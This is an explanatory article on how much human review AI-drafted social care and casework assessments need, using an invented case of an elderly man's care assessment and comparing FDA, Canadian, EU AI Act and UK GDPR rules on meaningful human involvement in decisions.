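# Matching human review of AI-drafted assessments to the decisions they inform

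## What an AI-drafted assessment is and what review is meant to do

An AI-drafted assessment is an account of a person's situation that an artificial-intelligence (AI) system has written, wholly or partly, and that a professional should check before anyone relies on it. Social workers, doctors, police officers, benefits caseworkers and consultants now sign these documents. Until one of them signs it, the text is only an AI draft. Human review is the usual safeguard against mistakes in the draft, and organisations that use these tools have to decide how much review each draft needs. This depends mostly on the role of the tool (what the AI contributes, from transcribing a conversation to recommending an outcome) and on the decision impact (how much the decision affects a person, how long the effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it).

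Social care in England is a good setting for studying AI-drafted assessments, because councils there adopted the tools early and their social workers make serious decisions about vulnerable people. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes dozens of English councils piloting "digital scribes", which record an assessment meeting, transcribe it and summarise it into a standard template. One product was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article drawing on research at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The government's first guidance to cover both children's and adults' services, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), came out only on 20 November 2026.

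### From the home visit to the decision

Mr Hall, an invented example, is 81, lives alone and has just come home from hospital. A social worker visits to find out what help he needs, asks if he minds being recorded, starts the app on a council phone and talks with him and his daughter for forty minutes.

The audio is the source record, the material from which the tool makes its draft. (In other settings the source record may be notes, files or data.) It leaves out some of what happened during the visit. Mr Hall says on the recording that he cooks for himself. The social worker can see a pile of unopened post on the cooker and Mr Hall holding the wall as he crosses the room, but the microphone picks up neither. For this reason the British Association of Social Workers advises practitioners to keep taking their own notes and to watch for non-verbal cues, as Community Care reports in *First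 practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*. Some of the sound may be missing too. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* includes a question for buyers about whether the software cuts out extended silences. Software that does so could remove a long pause before "I'm fine", which a social worker might want to remember.

Software then turns the speech into text, and a language model summarises the text. Newcastle City Council, which uses a product called Magic Notes in adult social care, has published details of this process. One company's speech-recognition model produces the transcript, with a second in reserve, and an OpenAI model writes the summary. Each step can add mistakes. The council lists wrong transcriptions of people with strong accents or atypical language as a risk, and a summary built on a misheard sentence will repeat the error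 in clear English.

Some tools go further and generate recommendations, or documents already formatted for a public body's systems, according to *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute's description of its research project. Agilisys' *AI for adult social care*, the supplier's own account, describes a tool at Wigan that drafts a needs assessment against the requirements of the Care Act, the main law on adult social care in England. Parker points out that "transcription tool" is now a rather misleading name.

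NHS England distinguishes extractive summaries, which lift their content directly from the transcript, from abstractive ones, which combine information into new text. A sentence in an abstractive summary may not match anything anyone said, so the reviewer has to check whether the conversation as a whole supports it rather than look for a matching quotation.

Suppose Mr Hall says he manages the stairs "on a good day", and his daughter says he has fallen twice this month and that she phones him every evening. The draft omits the falls and reads: "Mr Hall manages the stairs independently. His daughter visits daily."

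The missing falls are an omission, something relevant in the source record that the draft leaves out. Dropping the words "on a good day" is another omission, and it turned a worrying remark into a reassuring one. The daily visits are an unsupported addition, a statement that nothing in the source record supports. People often call such additions hallucinations, and they can be much worse than a wrong detail about a daughter. Parker recounts that social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers they had caught false reports of suicidal thoughts. All of these are consequential errors, meaning errors that could change the decision or harm the person if nobody corrects them. A misspelt street name would usually not be one.

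The post on the cooker belongs in neither group because it was never in the source record. Comparing the draft with the recording will therefore not reveal it. Only someone who was in the room, or who reads notes made there, can add it.

The reviewer is the person who checks the draft before use, in this case the same social worker who made the visit. Newcastle City Council tells its practitioners to review the transcript and make any amendments before pasting the text into the case management system, and not to treat the output as finished until they have reviewed it thoroughly. The reviewer then gives sign-off, a recorded approval of the document for use. After that, colleagues read the text as the social worker's assessment. Newcastle's supplier deletes audio within 120 days, so a colleague who doubts a sentence at the next annual review will probably have no recording to check it against.

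A team manager who has never met Mr Hall reads the assessment and decides what support the council will arrange. The manager is the decision-maker, the person with authority to make the decision that the document informs. On paper, Mr Hall copes with the stairs and sees his daughter every day, so the manager doesn't approve a morning visit or order a second handrail, and Mr Hall continues to climb the stairs alone.

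An error in a summary can affect the person it describes even if the software never recommends anything. The tool in this story made no decisions, but the manager knew Mr Hall only through the document. Newcastle's statement that Magic Notes "does not automate decisions" would be true of this tool too. Yet the council also says that the summaries inform care planning and assessments.

### Three jobs under one name

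Official instructions require a human to review the draft. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) is building a tool for council officers who make home visits, and its *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) promises that no AI-generated text will reach a case record without an officer's review. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) says that when care providers use AI to write care plans, a member of staff must review the plan to make sure it is accurate. NHS England wants users to "review and approve" outputs before any further action. These similar instructions cover at least two different kinds of work, and a third that they mostly leave unstated.

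The most literal job of review is to correct the document. The reviewer checks the draft against the source record to see whether it reports the visit faithfully. Done properly, this would restore the falls and remove the daily visits. It takes time and access to the source record, but a reviewer who has never met Mr Hall could do much of it. Even a draft that matches the recording perfectly could still support a poor decision, because what Mr Hall said about his cooking was not true.

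Judging the case afresh means asking instead what this man needs. The reviewer forms a view from all the evidence, including whatever the microphone missed, and only then compares that view with the draft. This takes professional knowledge and the authority to disagree, which organisations tend to assume reviewers have but do not always give them. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, explains why people who oversee automated systems hold back from overruling them. Some fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Others feel unqualified to challenge it, and some have no power to change anything, like the advisory group to England's exams regulator in 2020, which could not alter how the regulator applied its grading algorithm. The EDPS is writing about systems that make or recommend decisions,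 so the warning applies less to a plain summary than to a draft that ends with "no eligible needs", a conclusion that a junior social worker may hesitate to delete.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants, makes both jobs harder. A tired reviewer may well accept "manages the stairs independently" in a tidy paragraph, even after hearing Mr Hall say something else two days earlier. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens, but the risk is reason enough not to treat the presence of a reviewer as proof that the draft was checked.

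The remaining job of review is taking responsibility for the result. Sign-off records who answers for the document. Under Newcastle City Council's arrangements, the practitioner answers for the content as well as the decision. This is useful because it gives Mr Hall's daughter a named person to complain to and gives that person a reason to read carefully. But a signature takes a second and corrects nothing by itself. The EDPS defines oversight as effective only if human involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm, and a signature alone would not meet that definition. Parker also objects that the arrangement is unfair to social workers, who carry full responsibility for these tools but may be unable to spot some of the risks from their position, such as a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries.

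In practice, a person can easily do one of the three jobs without doing the others. An administrator could correct Mr Hall's draft against the recording without being competent to judge what he needs. His social worker could reach the right view of his needs but leave the incorrect sentence about the stairs in the file, where it would mislead the next reader. Anyone with a login can sign the draft without doing either job. A council that writes "a human must review every draft" into its policy has not specified which of these jobs it requires, or who should do them.

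### Why one rule for every document fails

Councils have told MHCLG that "Nothing AI-generated should go onto a case without being checked." This is hard to dispute as a minimum, but it leaves open how closely to check. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a commentary from an adult social care advice organisation. Parker reports that some of the social workers spent a few minutes checking an output and others spent hours, and that nobody could say how much was enough.

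The case for buying these tools rests on saving time, and closely checking every draft could use up most of what they save. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that Swindon's pilot cut the time to write up an assessment from four hours to one and a half. The department doesn't break down the hour and a half, so it may already include some checking. But if a social worker spent two more hours checking the draft against the recording, only half an hour of the saving would remain.

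The saved hours may not be available for review. Parker argues that employers should protect them for that purpose, but mentions a team leader who thought they could one day be used to meet service targets, such as bigger caseloads. In *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*, Eichler (2026) reports that the county council is cutting more than 20 jobs that an AI tool could help to replace. Under that kind of pressure, staff who are required to read every page closely are likely to skim, then sign as if they had read it all.

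Light checking of every assessment takes little time but fails the people with most at stake. A quick read will catch a garbled name but will probably miss the omission of Mr Hall's falls, because the draft reads well without them. Parker says more generally that errors in summaries and decision support may be harder to see than errors in transcripts and can do more damage.

An imaginary council shows the size of the problem. Its numbers are invented. Each month its staff produce 1,000 AI drafts:

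- 600 are notes of internal meetings.
- 300 are annual care reviews, in which a social worker looks again at a person's existing support and may change it. (The word "review" here refers to the person's care and has nothing to do with checking the draft.)
- 100 are assessments that decide whether someone is eligible for support, or whether the council must take safeguarding action, which means stepping in to protect a person from abuse or neglect.

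If every draft gets the same amount of checking time, 60% of that time goes on meeting notes and 10% on the assessments. Checking each draft for one more minute takes the council an extra 1,000 minutes a month, nearly 17 hours. If the council spent that extra time only on the 100 assessments, each would get ten more minutes, enough to listen again to the recording of what Mr Hall said about the stairs.

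Sorting by document type is only a rough first step. Most of the 600 meeting notes will concern rotas and budgets, but one may record a colleague's worry about bruises on a resident's arm, and a manager may act on that note the same afternoon.

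## Grading a use by the role of the tool and the impact of the decision

The same app can produce the same kinds of mistakes in a safeguarding assessment as in a note of a rota meeting. The mistakes matter more in the assessment because of the decisions people use it to make. The level of review therefore has to reflect both the role of the tool and the impact of the decision.

Software that allocates staff parking spaces fully controls a fairly trivial decision. Software that only transcribes a child protection meeting has a much smaller role, but a wrong sentence in the transcript could help to separate a child from her parents. Governments and regulators have written several schemes that consider both the tool's role and the decision's impact. They designed them mostly for systems that score, rank or decide, so some of the rules fit AI drafts badly.

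### Influence depends on what else the decision-maker knows

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one of the simplest schemes. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug regulation, it asks companies to rate "model influence" and "decision consequence". Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence on the same question. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. Together they determine the model's risk, and the higher the risk, the more proof the FDA wants that the model works.

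In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model predicts which trial participants are unlikely to suffer it. Those participants go home after a dose, while the others stay in hospital under observation. The model's influence is high because nothing else determines who goes home, and the consequence is high because a wrong prediction could kill someone. In another example, a model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are. Errors could also hurt patients, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from each batch, so less depends on the model and its risk rating is lower.

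The vials show that a tool's influence depends on its surroundings. Ranking tools by function, with transcription at the bottom and recommendation near the top, can therefore understate the influence of a summary. Suppose the social worker who visited Mr Hall also decided what support he should get. That person would remember the post on the cooker and the hand on the wall, and the summary would be one piece of evidence among several. The team manager who actually decides has only the document, so the same summary has far more influence on the decision.

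A council can therefore judge a tool's role by asking what the decision-maker would still know if the draft were wrong, which for Mr Hall's manager is almost nothing.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a much more detailed scheme and covers about 97 federal institutions. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government last amended it on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing.

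The directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before using such a system, a department completes the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The department's score, as a percentage of that maximum, places the project in one of four levels.

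| Level | Score | Points (rounded) | Likely effect of the decision | Peer review of the system | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | 0–43 | Little or none, brief, reversible | None | System may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | 44–85 | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | At least one expert | System may decide without direct human involvement |
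| III | 51–75% | 86–127 | High, ongoing, hard to reverse | At least one expert | A human takes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | 128–169 | Very high, permanent, irreversible | At least two experts, two independent reports | A human takes the final decision |

In peer review, outside experts examine the system and its paperwork before launch, not individual drafts. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for this and calls for reviewers with at least five years' relevant experience. They first check the department's answers to the questionnaire. If they find discrepancies that would require a new assessment, they should pause until the department has addressed them, because everything else depends on the level being right.

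The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* separates Levels I and II from Levels III and IV in its requirements for human involvement. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the proposals that preceded the 2025 amendment, kept this division and described the work in more detail. People would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system at Levels I and II, and would review its decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness at Levels III and IV.

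Requiring a human to take the final decision adds very little when a tool only drafts. A human already decides what help Mr Hall gets, and would at any level. The rule usefully stops a department from letting software refuse a benefit by itself, but it wouldn't get anyone to compare a summary with a recording. The proposed wording about accuracy comes closer, but it refers to decisions and recommendations, and a summary is neither.

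The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that moves active claims up the queue record 30 points under an earlier version of the questionnaire. That score put the project at Level I, the lowest level, which required neither peer review nor direct human involvement in decisions.

### How good safeguards can lower the level

The questionnaire also has 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points. They cover whom the department consulted and how it handles data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If the project earns at least 80% of those points, the department deducts 15% from the project's risk score; otherwise it deducts nothing.

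A project with 90 of the 169 possible risk points scores 53%, which puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If it also earns 62 of the 77 possible mitigation points, just over 80%, its risk score drops by 13.5 points to 76.5, or 45%. That puts it at Level II, where the directive lets the system decide without direct human involvement. One expert peer reviewer is enough at either level, but the project no longer needs approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official.

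With 61 mitigation points instead of 62, the same project would have stayed at Level III. A single point on consultation or privacy can therefore determine whether a human has to make the decision. Any project with 86 to 99 risk points can drop a level in the same way. A project with 149 points, or 88% of the maximum, can drop from Level IV to Level III, where it needs one expert reviewer instead of two.

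The mitigation answers in the questionnaire count while the department is still working out a project's impact level. Once the level is set, the directive prescribes measures for it, such as peer review and training, and carrying them out doesn't lower the level. The Government of Canada is referring to these prescribed measures when it states in the tool's guidance that implementing mitigation measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project".

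In practice the two are harder to separate. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and under the guidance they should use the first result to plan their safeguards. A new assessment with updated information can change the level. So a project could start at Level III, improve its consultation and privacy arrangements, and enter service at Level II, where a human decision is not required.

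Good safeguards mostly make an error less likely, but they don't make the loss of a benefit any less harmful to the person who loses it. Under the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), agencies rate the "inherent risk" of a use before adding any new controls, and treat the risk that remains afterwards as a separate quantity. The deduction does reward departments for taking care, it is capped at 15%, and peer reviewers check the answers behind it. An organisation setting its own review levels would still do better to follow Australia, because otherwise it may use the existence of review as a reason to do less of it.

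Another limitation of the Canadian score is that it measures the risk of a whole project, and decision impact makes up only about a third of it. The sections on the decision and its impact are worth 60 points together, compared with 55 for the section on data. A system that earned all 60 and no other points would score 36% and land at Level II, even if its decisions could seriously harm people. This extreme case is unlikely because real systems pick up points in other sections. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so not knowing about a risk can lower the score.

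### The European exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act uses a yes-or-no test instead of four levels. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, policing, asylum and access to essential public benefits and services. An AI system that its supplier intends for one of these uses is normally "high-risk" and must meet legal requirements, including human oversight under Article 14.

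Article 6(3) lets some of these systems out. The supplier can claim an exemption if the system does at least one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for
- improving something a person has already finished, such as correcting the grammar of a written decision
- looking for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher whose marks are out of line
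- a task that is preparatory to an assessment, such as indexing a file

The supplier makes this judgement itself. It cannot claim the exemption for a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or behaviour.

The EU has postponed the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms. The amending regulation that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

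In May 2026 the European Commission published its reading of the exemption in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The compliance firm Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably start from them.

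Several of the Commission's examples resemble work in a council's social care department. A system that decides who gets priority for limited home-care hours is high-risk. So is a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular applicant, even though the caseworker makes the decision. A chatbot that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt.

The Commission also exempts a tool that transcribes a conversation between a caseworker and an applicant and writes a summary for use in deciding eligibility. The tool used at Mr Hall's house did almost exactly this. The exemption holds as long as the caseworker was present and "is able to check the summary", so that the summary supports the decision without being decisive. A tool that summarises medical reports is exempt only if the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

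These conditions fit awkwardly with another part of the same document, where the European Commission says that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls within Annex III, and that a supplier can't avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring it. Human involvement may count only as evidence that the tool's task really is narrow or preparatory. Yet in both summary examples the exemption depends heavily on a person's checking. If that person skims, the summary may well become decisive, and the tool will already be exempt from the rules that would have required effective oversight.

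Mr Hall's case doesn't clearly meet the condition either. The social worker was present and could check the summary, but the manager who made the decision wasn't there. The Commission's example assumes that the same caseworker checks the summary and makes the decision.

### Whether a summary is only preparatory

Canada treats the same kind of tool differently. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system counts as partly automating a decision if it generates a summary that an officer sees during the decision-making process. One listed example is a summary of client information that helps officers determine eligibility. The directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. It does not cover a summary of an unclassified news article for colleagues.

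The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a system can be in scope in Canada without being high-impact. For any system in scope, the department must fill in the questionnaire, publish the result and follow the rules for the resulting impact level. In the EU, a system outside the high-risk class is exempt from most of the requirements. A regulator with only two classes has more reason to keep modest tools out of the stricter one, since full high-risk duties for every dictation app would be hard to justify.

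Even so, Canada has the better account of what a summary does. The European Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly. In its view, a system that labels information as "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding is making a value judgement, which is more than a narrow procedural task. A tool that files visa documents into folders stays exempt only if it doesn't hide or filter out any of them. But a summary has to filter, because it keeps what seems useful and drops the rest. The draft about Mr Hall left out two falls, and the manager had no way of knowing that anything was missing.

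The Commission could reply that omitting the falls was a malfunction. Classification depends on what the supplier intends the system to do, and nobody intended it to omit them. This reasoning is reasonable for deciding whether a product may be sold and under what conditions. It is much less help to someone deciding how carefully to check the output, because the purpose of checking is to find errors.

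"Preparatory" mostly describes when a task happens. The Commission also considers the task's role and how close it is to the final human decision, and the exemption is available only where the output has no effect on the substance of that decision. By that standard, a summary may well be preparatory if the decision-maker reads it alongside the full record, but it is hard to call it preparatory if they read it instead of the record.

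The tools are also moving beyond plain summaries. The Commission accepts neutral summaries of asylum interviews as preparatory, but not a system that assesses credibility or links the applicant's statements to the legal framework. Wigan's tool, described earlier, drafts needs assessments against the requirements of the Care Act. EU law doesn't govern those assessments, but if it did, a tool like this probably wouldn't count as preparatory. Suppliers can't avoid the rule by splitting up a product. The Commission treats a transcription module and the recommendation module it feeds as a single system if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals.

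The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in which a language model summarised asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide the claims. Mistakes in these decisions can be fatal. The tool saved 23 minutes per case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot.

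Across 100 claims, that is about 38 hours saved and nine faulty summaries. The 9% includes summaries whose only fault was a missing reference, which would annoy a caseworker but might not mislead anyone. It also excludes faults that nobody found, and a reader can easily miss that a fluent summary has left out a threat from the police back home. The true rate of consequential errors could therefore be lower or higher than 9%.

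Staff can remove bad summaries during a pilot, but in everyday use somebody has to find them first by going back to the transcript. If that took a caseworker 23 minutes per case, the tool would save no time.

Neither the Canadian nor the EU scheme binds the Home Office. Canada's would cover the summaries, and Level IV is the closest match because a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution. Under the Commission's draft, the same tool would probably be exempt as long as its supplier intended it to produce neutral summaries. The exemption doesn't cover a system that introduces elements the applicant never mentioned. A language model that invents a detail does this, but the Commission seems to mean systems intended to add such elements, not those that add them by mistake. If so, the tool would stay exempt whether 9% or 30% of its summaries were faulty.

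The legal class of a tool is therefore a poor guide to the level of review it needs. The asylum summaries need close review because of the decision's impact on the applicant, and because they may be the main thing a busy caseworker reads.

### Grading the imaginary council's documents

The imaginary council described earlier could grade its monthly drafts by starting with the impact of the decision and then adjusting for the role of the tool. A modest role would justify a lower grade only if the decision-maker had good evidence from other sources.

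Three grades are probably enough. In a light review, someone who was there checks that the draft makes sense. In a standard review, the reviewer also checks the statements the decision depends on against the source record. In a close review, the reviewer checks the whole draft against the source record and forms an independent view of the case.

| Document | Influence of the draft | Decision impact | Starting grade | Reason to raise it |
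|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal meeting notes (600) | Low: most readers attended the meeting | Usually none for any individual | Light | Someone may act on a remark about a particular person |
| Annual care reviews (300) | High: often the manager's only account | Moderate if support rightly continues, serious if it is wrong | Standard | Support may fall, or the person's situation has changed |
| Eligibility and safeguarding assessments (100) | High, and higher still if the tool suggests an outcome | Serious, often long-lasting, sometimes irreversible | Close | Already at the top grade |

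The assessments are the easiest to grade. Refusing support can leave someone like Mr Hall without help for months, and a safeguarding mistake can leave a person with an abuser. The council might reasonably check less of the draft if the manager had been at the visit, but it would need to be sure that managers routinely attend visits.

Annual care reviews are harder to grade. The council should give the closest attention to drafts that propose a cut, but a draft that recommends no change may not be safe either. Suppose Mr Hall already had some support, and the draft of his next annual review left out his falls in the same way. Because of that omission, the draft would propose continuing the same support, and the council would grade a dangerous draft as routine.

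The grade must therefore depend partly on information outside the draft. A recent hospital stay, a fall, a complaint or the loss of a family carer would be a good reason to give a care review a higher grade, whatever the draft recommends. Many of these facts should already be in the council's records.

Meeting notes raise the same problem. If the tool leaves out a colleague's worry about bruises on a resident's arm, the note appears to be only about rotas, and nobody who reads only the note will give it a higher grade. Someone who was at the meeting has to set the grade, and should do so before relying on the draft. Asking the tool to flag sensitive notes might help as an extra check, but a model that left the remark out of the summary could also fail to flag it.

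If total checking time is fixed, raising more documents to the close grade leaves less time for each. Suppose that in one month 30 care reviews propose a cut, another 40 concern people whose situation has changed, and five meeting notes contain a worry about someone's safety. Adding these to the 100 assessments already in the close grade would bring it to 175 documents. The council's extra 1,000 minutes of checking time would then allow a little under six minutes for each document instead of ten.

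## What the law requires of a reviewer when the decision is significant

A council can choose its own grades of review for most documents. When a decision seriously affects someone, the law also sets a minimum, though rarely by ordering anyone to check a draft. Under UK and EU data protection law, the requirements depend on whether a person really took the decision. If nobody did, the organisation must meet extra conditions, and sometimes it may not take the decision that way at all. The reviewer's few minutes with the draft can determine whether these restrictions apply.

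### The UK test

The UK rules are in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added them, and *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) dates the new safeguards from 5 February 2026. The rules cover any "significant decision", meaning one that has a legal effect on a person or affects them to a similar degree. Under Article 22A, such a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

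The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, gives the fullest official reading of that phrase in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). This is part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), published on 31 March 2026. The Information Commission took over the regulator's functions on 30 September and still uses the initials ICO, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO counts approving or refusing access to a public service as a legal effect, so the decision about Mr Hall's support is clearly significant.

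When a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Article 22B sets stricter rules for decisions that use special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. An organisation may take such a decision solely by automated means only if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind it, or if a substantial public interest condition applies and the decision also has a basis in a contract or the law.

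Before February, the law prohibited most solely automated significant decisions, whatever data they used. The ICO describes the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*.

Much of the prohibition still applies in social care, because hardly anyone could write a care assessment without health data. Mr Hall's file, for example, includes a hospital stay. If nobody was meaningfully involved in refusing him a morning visit, the council may have acted unlawfully, and offering him an appeal afterwards would not change that. His consent probably doesn't help the council either. He said he didn't mind being recorded, but he didn't explicitly agree to let software decide his case.

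Article 22A requires "meaningful" human involvement, but Parliament set a weaker test for the intelligence services in the same Act. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An official who had that opportunity and ignored it would satisfy this test but not Article 22A, which requires actual involvement.

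Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London Councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes this as a power to "greenlight" types of processing. In principle, a minister could use it to accept a very limited form of review as meaningful, or to rule one out.

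### Five criteria and a rule on timing

The ICO's draft guidance gives five criteria for the human involved in a decision. That person should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
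- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision rests

The list is not exhaustive, so an organisation that ticks all five could still fail.

In Mr Hall's case, the social worker, who was at the visit, can influence the outcome by correcting the draft, but only the team manager has the authority to grant or refuse the support. The ICO's criteria describe one person with both the knowledge and the authority, so a council that divides the work between two people should check that at least one of them meets all the criteria.

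The training criterion is hard to apply to language models. Nobody at the council could explain why the software left two falls out of a summary, and probably nobody at the supplier could either. A workable reading is that the reviewer should know what the tool cannot pick up from audio and what kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet with AI drafts. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the attendance data before issuing a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. But attendance data is short and easy to read. The equivalent for Mr Hall would be the recording, the transcript or the social worker's notes, and a manager who reads only the summary has seen none of them. The council could argue that the summary is itself the data the manager relied on, but that argument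 gets weaker the more the software shaped the summary.

The ICO expects the person to apply the criteria "every time they make a decision about a person". Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Suppose a manager examined ten of the imaginary council's 100 monthly eligibility and safeguarding assessments and accepted the software's conclusions in the rest. Even if the ten were human decisions, the other 90 would be solely automated. Sampling is still useful for finding out how well reviewers are doing. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human was involved.

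The reviewer must be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change it. If the council writes to Mr Hall on Monday to refuse support and the social worker reads the draft on Wednesday, the review comes too late, however good it is. The ICO also excludes earlier work by the people who designed the system, and it treats a decision as automated when a human only enters the data and the system does the rest. This could surprise social workers, because a forty-minute visit feels like deep involvement in a case. But if the visit only produces a recording from which the software reaches a conclusion, the social worker has arguably just supplied the input.

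Police forces work under parallel rules in the same Act, but they can omit the usual safeguards where necessary for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision afterwards, as soon as reasonably practicable, and a human must be meaningfully involved.

### The guidance is still a draft

The five criteria could still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the guidance on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *Technology* lists the guidance as being drafted, with the final version expected in "Winter 2026". On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still referred to the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The criteria are also the regulator's interpretation, which a court need not share.

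An organisation would be unwise to wait for the final text, because Articles 22A to 22D already apply. In *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its recruitment report, the ICO maintains that these articles clarify a position from its earlier guidance. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the new guidance will also feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

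### Employers who thought a person was deciding

*Recruitment rewired*, which the ICO published on the same day as the draft guidance, is the best evidence of how organisations misjudge their own legal position. The ICO talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" and so needed more safeguards than they seemed to have.

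According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), most employers had thought they were using the tools as decision support. The ICO is more cautious in its *Key findings*, warning that some employers "may incorrectly assess" their tools in this way.

In one of the ICO's examples, a tool sorts job candidates into colour bands. Some of the "amber" candidates may get a proper look, but the manager rubber-stamps the rejection of the "red" ones. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The same employer may carefully weigh the score, profile and answers of the candidate it hires, so the human attention goes to the people who need protection least.

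Social care could easily repeat this pattern. A manager who has to fund a care package has a financial reason to question a draft that recommends one. A draft that finds "no eligible needs" costs nothing, so the manager has no such reason to question it, even though that finding could leave Mr Hall without help on the stairs.

The employers volunteered to talk, and the ICO stresses that it did not audit or investigate them. Volunteers may well be more careful than other employers, in which case the problem is more widespread than the report suggests, but 30-odd conversations can't establish how common it is. The regulator also wrote to 16 organisations likely to be making automated decisions about jobseekers, and all committed to act on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026).

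The findings cast doubt on more reassuring figures. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey of organisations that had adopted AI. In the survey, 84% reported checking automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. The organisations were describing their own practices, and many of the employers in the recruitment report would presumably have given similar answers.

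### When the score is already the decision

The EU kept the older approach. Article 22 of its GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. EU data protection authorities have long held that token human involvement doesn't stop a decision from being solely automated. According to Shoosmiths, they look for someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision".

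The Court of Justice of the EU went further on 7 December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

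The judges worried that counting only the lender's final step would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would escape the rules and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The ruling focuses on how much weight the output carries, and having a person at the end of the process doesn't necessarily change that weight.

By the reasoning in SCHUFA, if managers nearly always accept an AI draft that ends in "no eligible needs", a court might treat the draft as the decision. A plain summary is further from that case, which concerned a numerical prediction, because it offers no verdict to accept. UK courts don't have to follow the ruling, which came after Brexit, but they may take it into account. The ICO's draft defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what someone does, which could allow a similar result in the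 UK.

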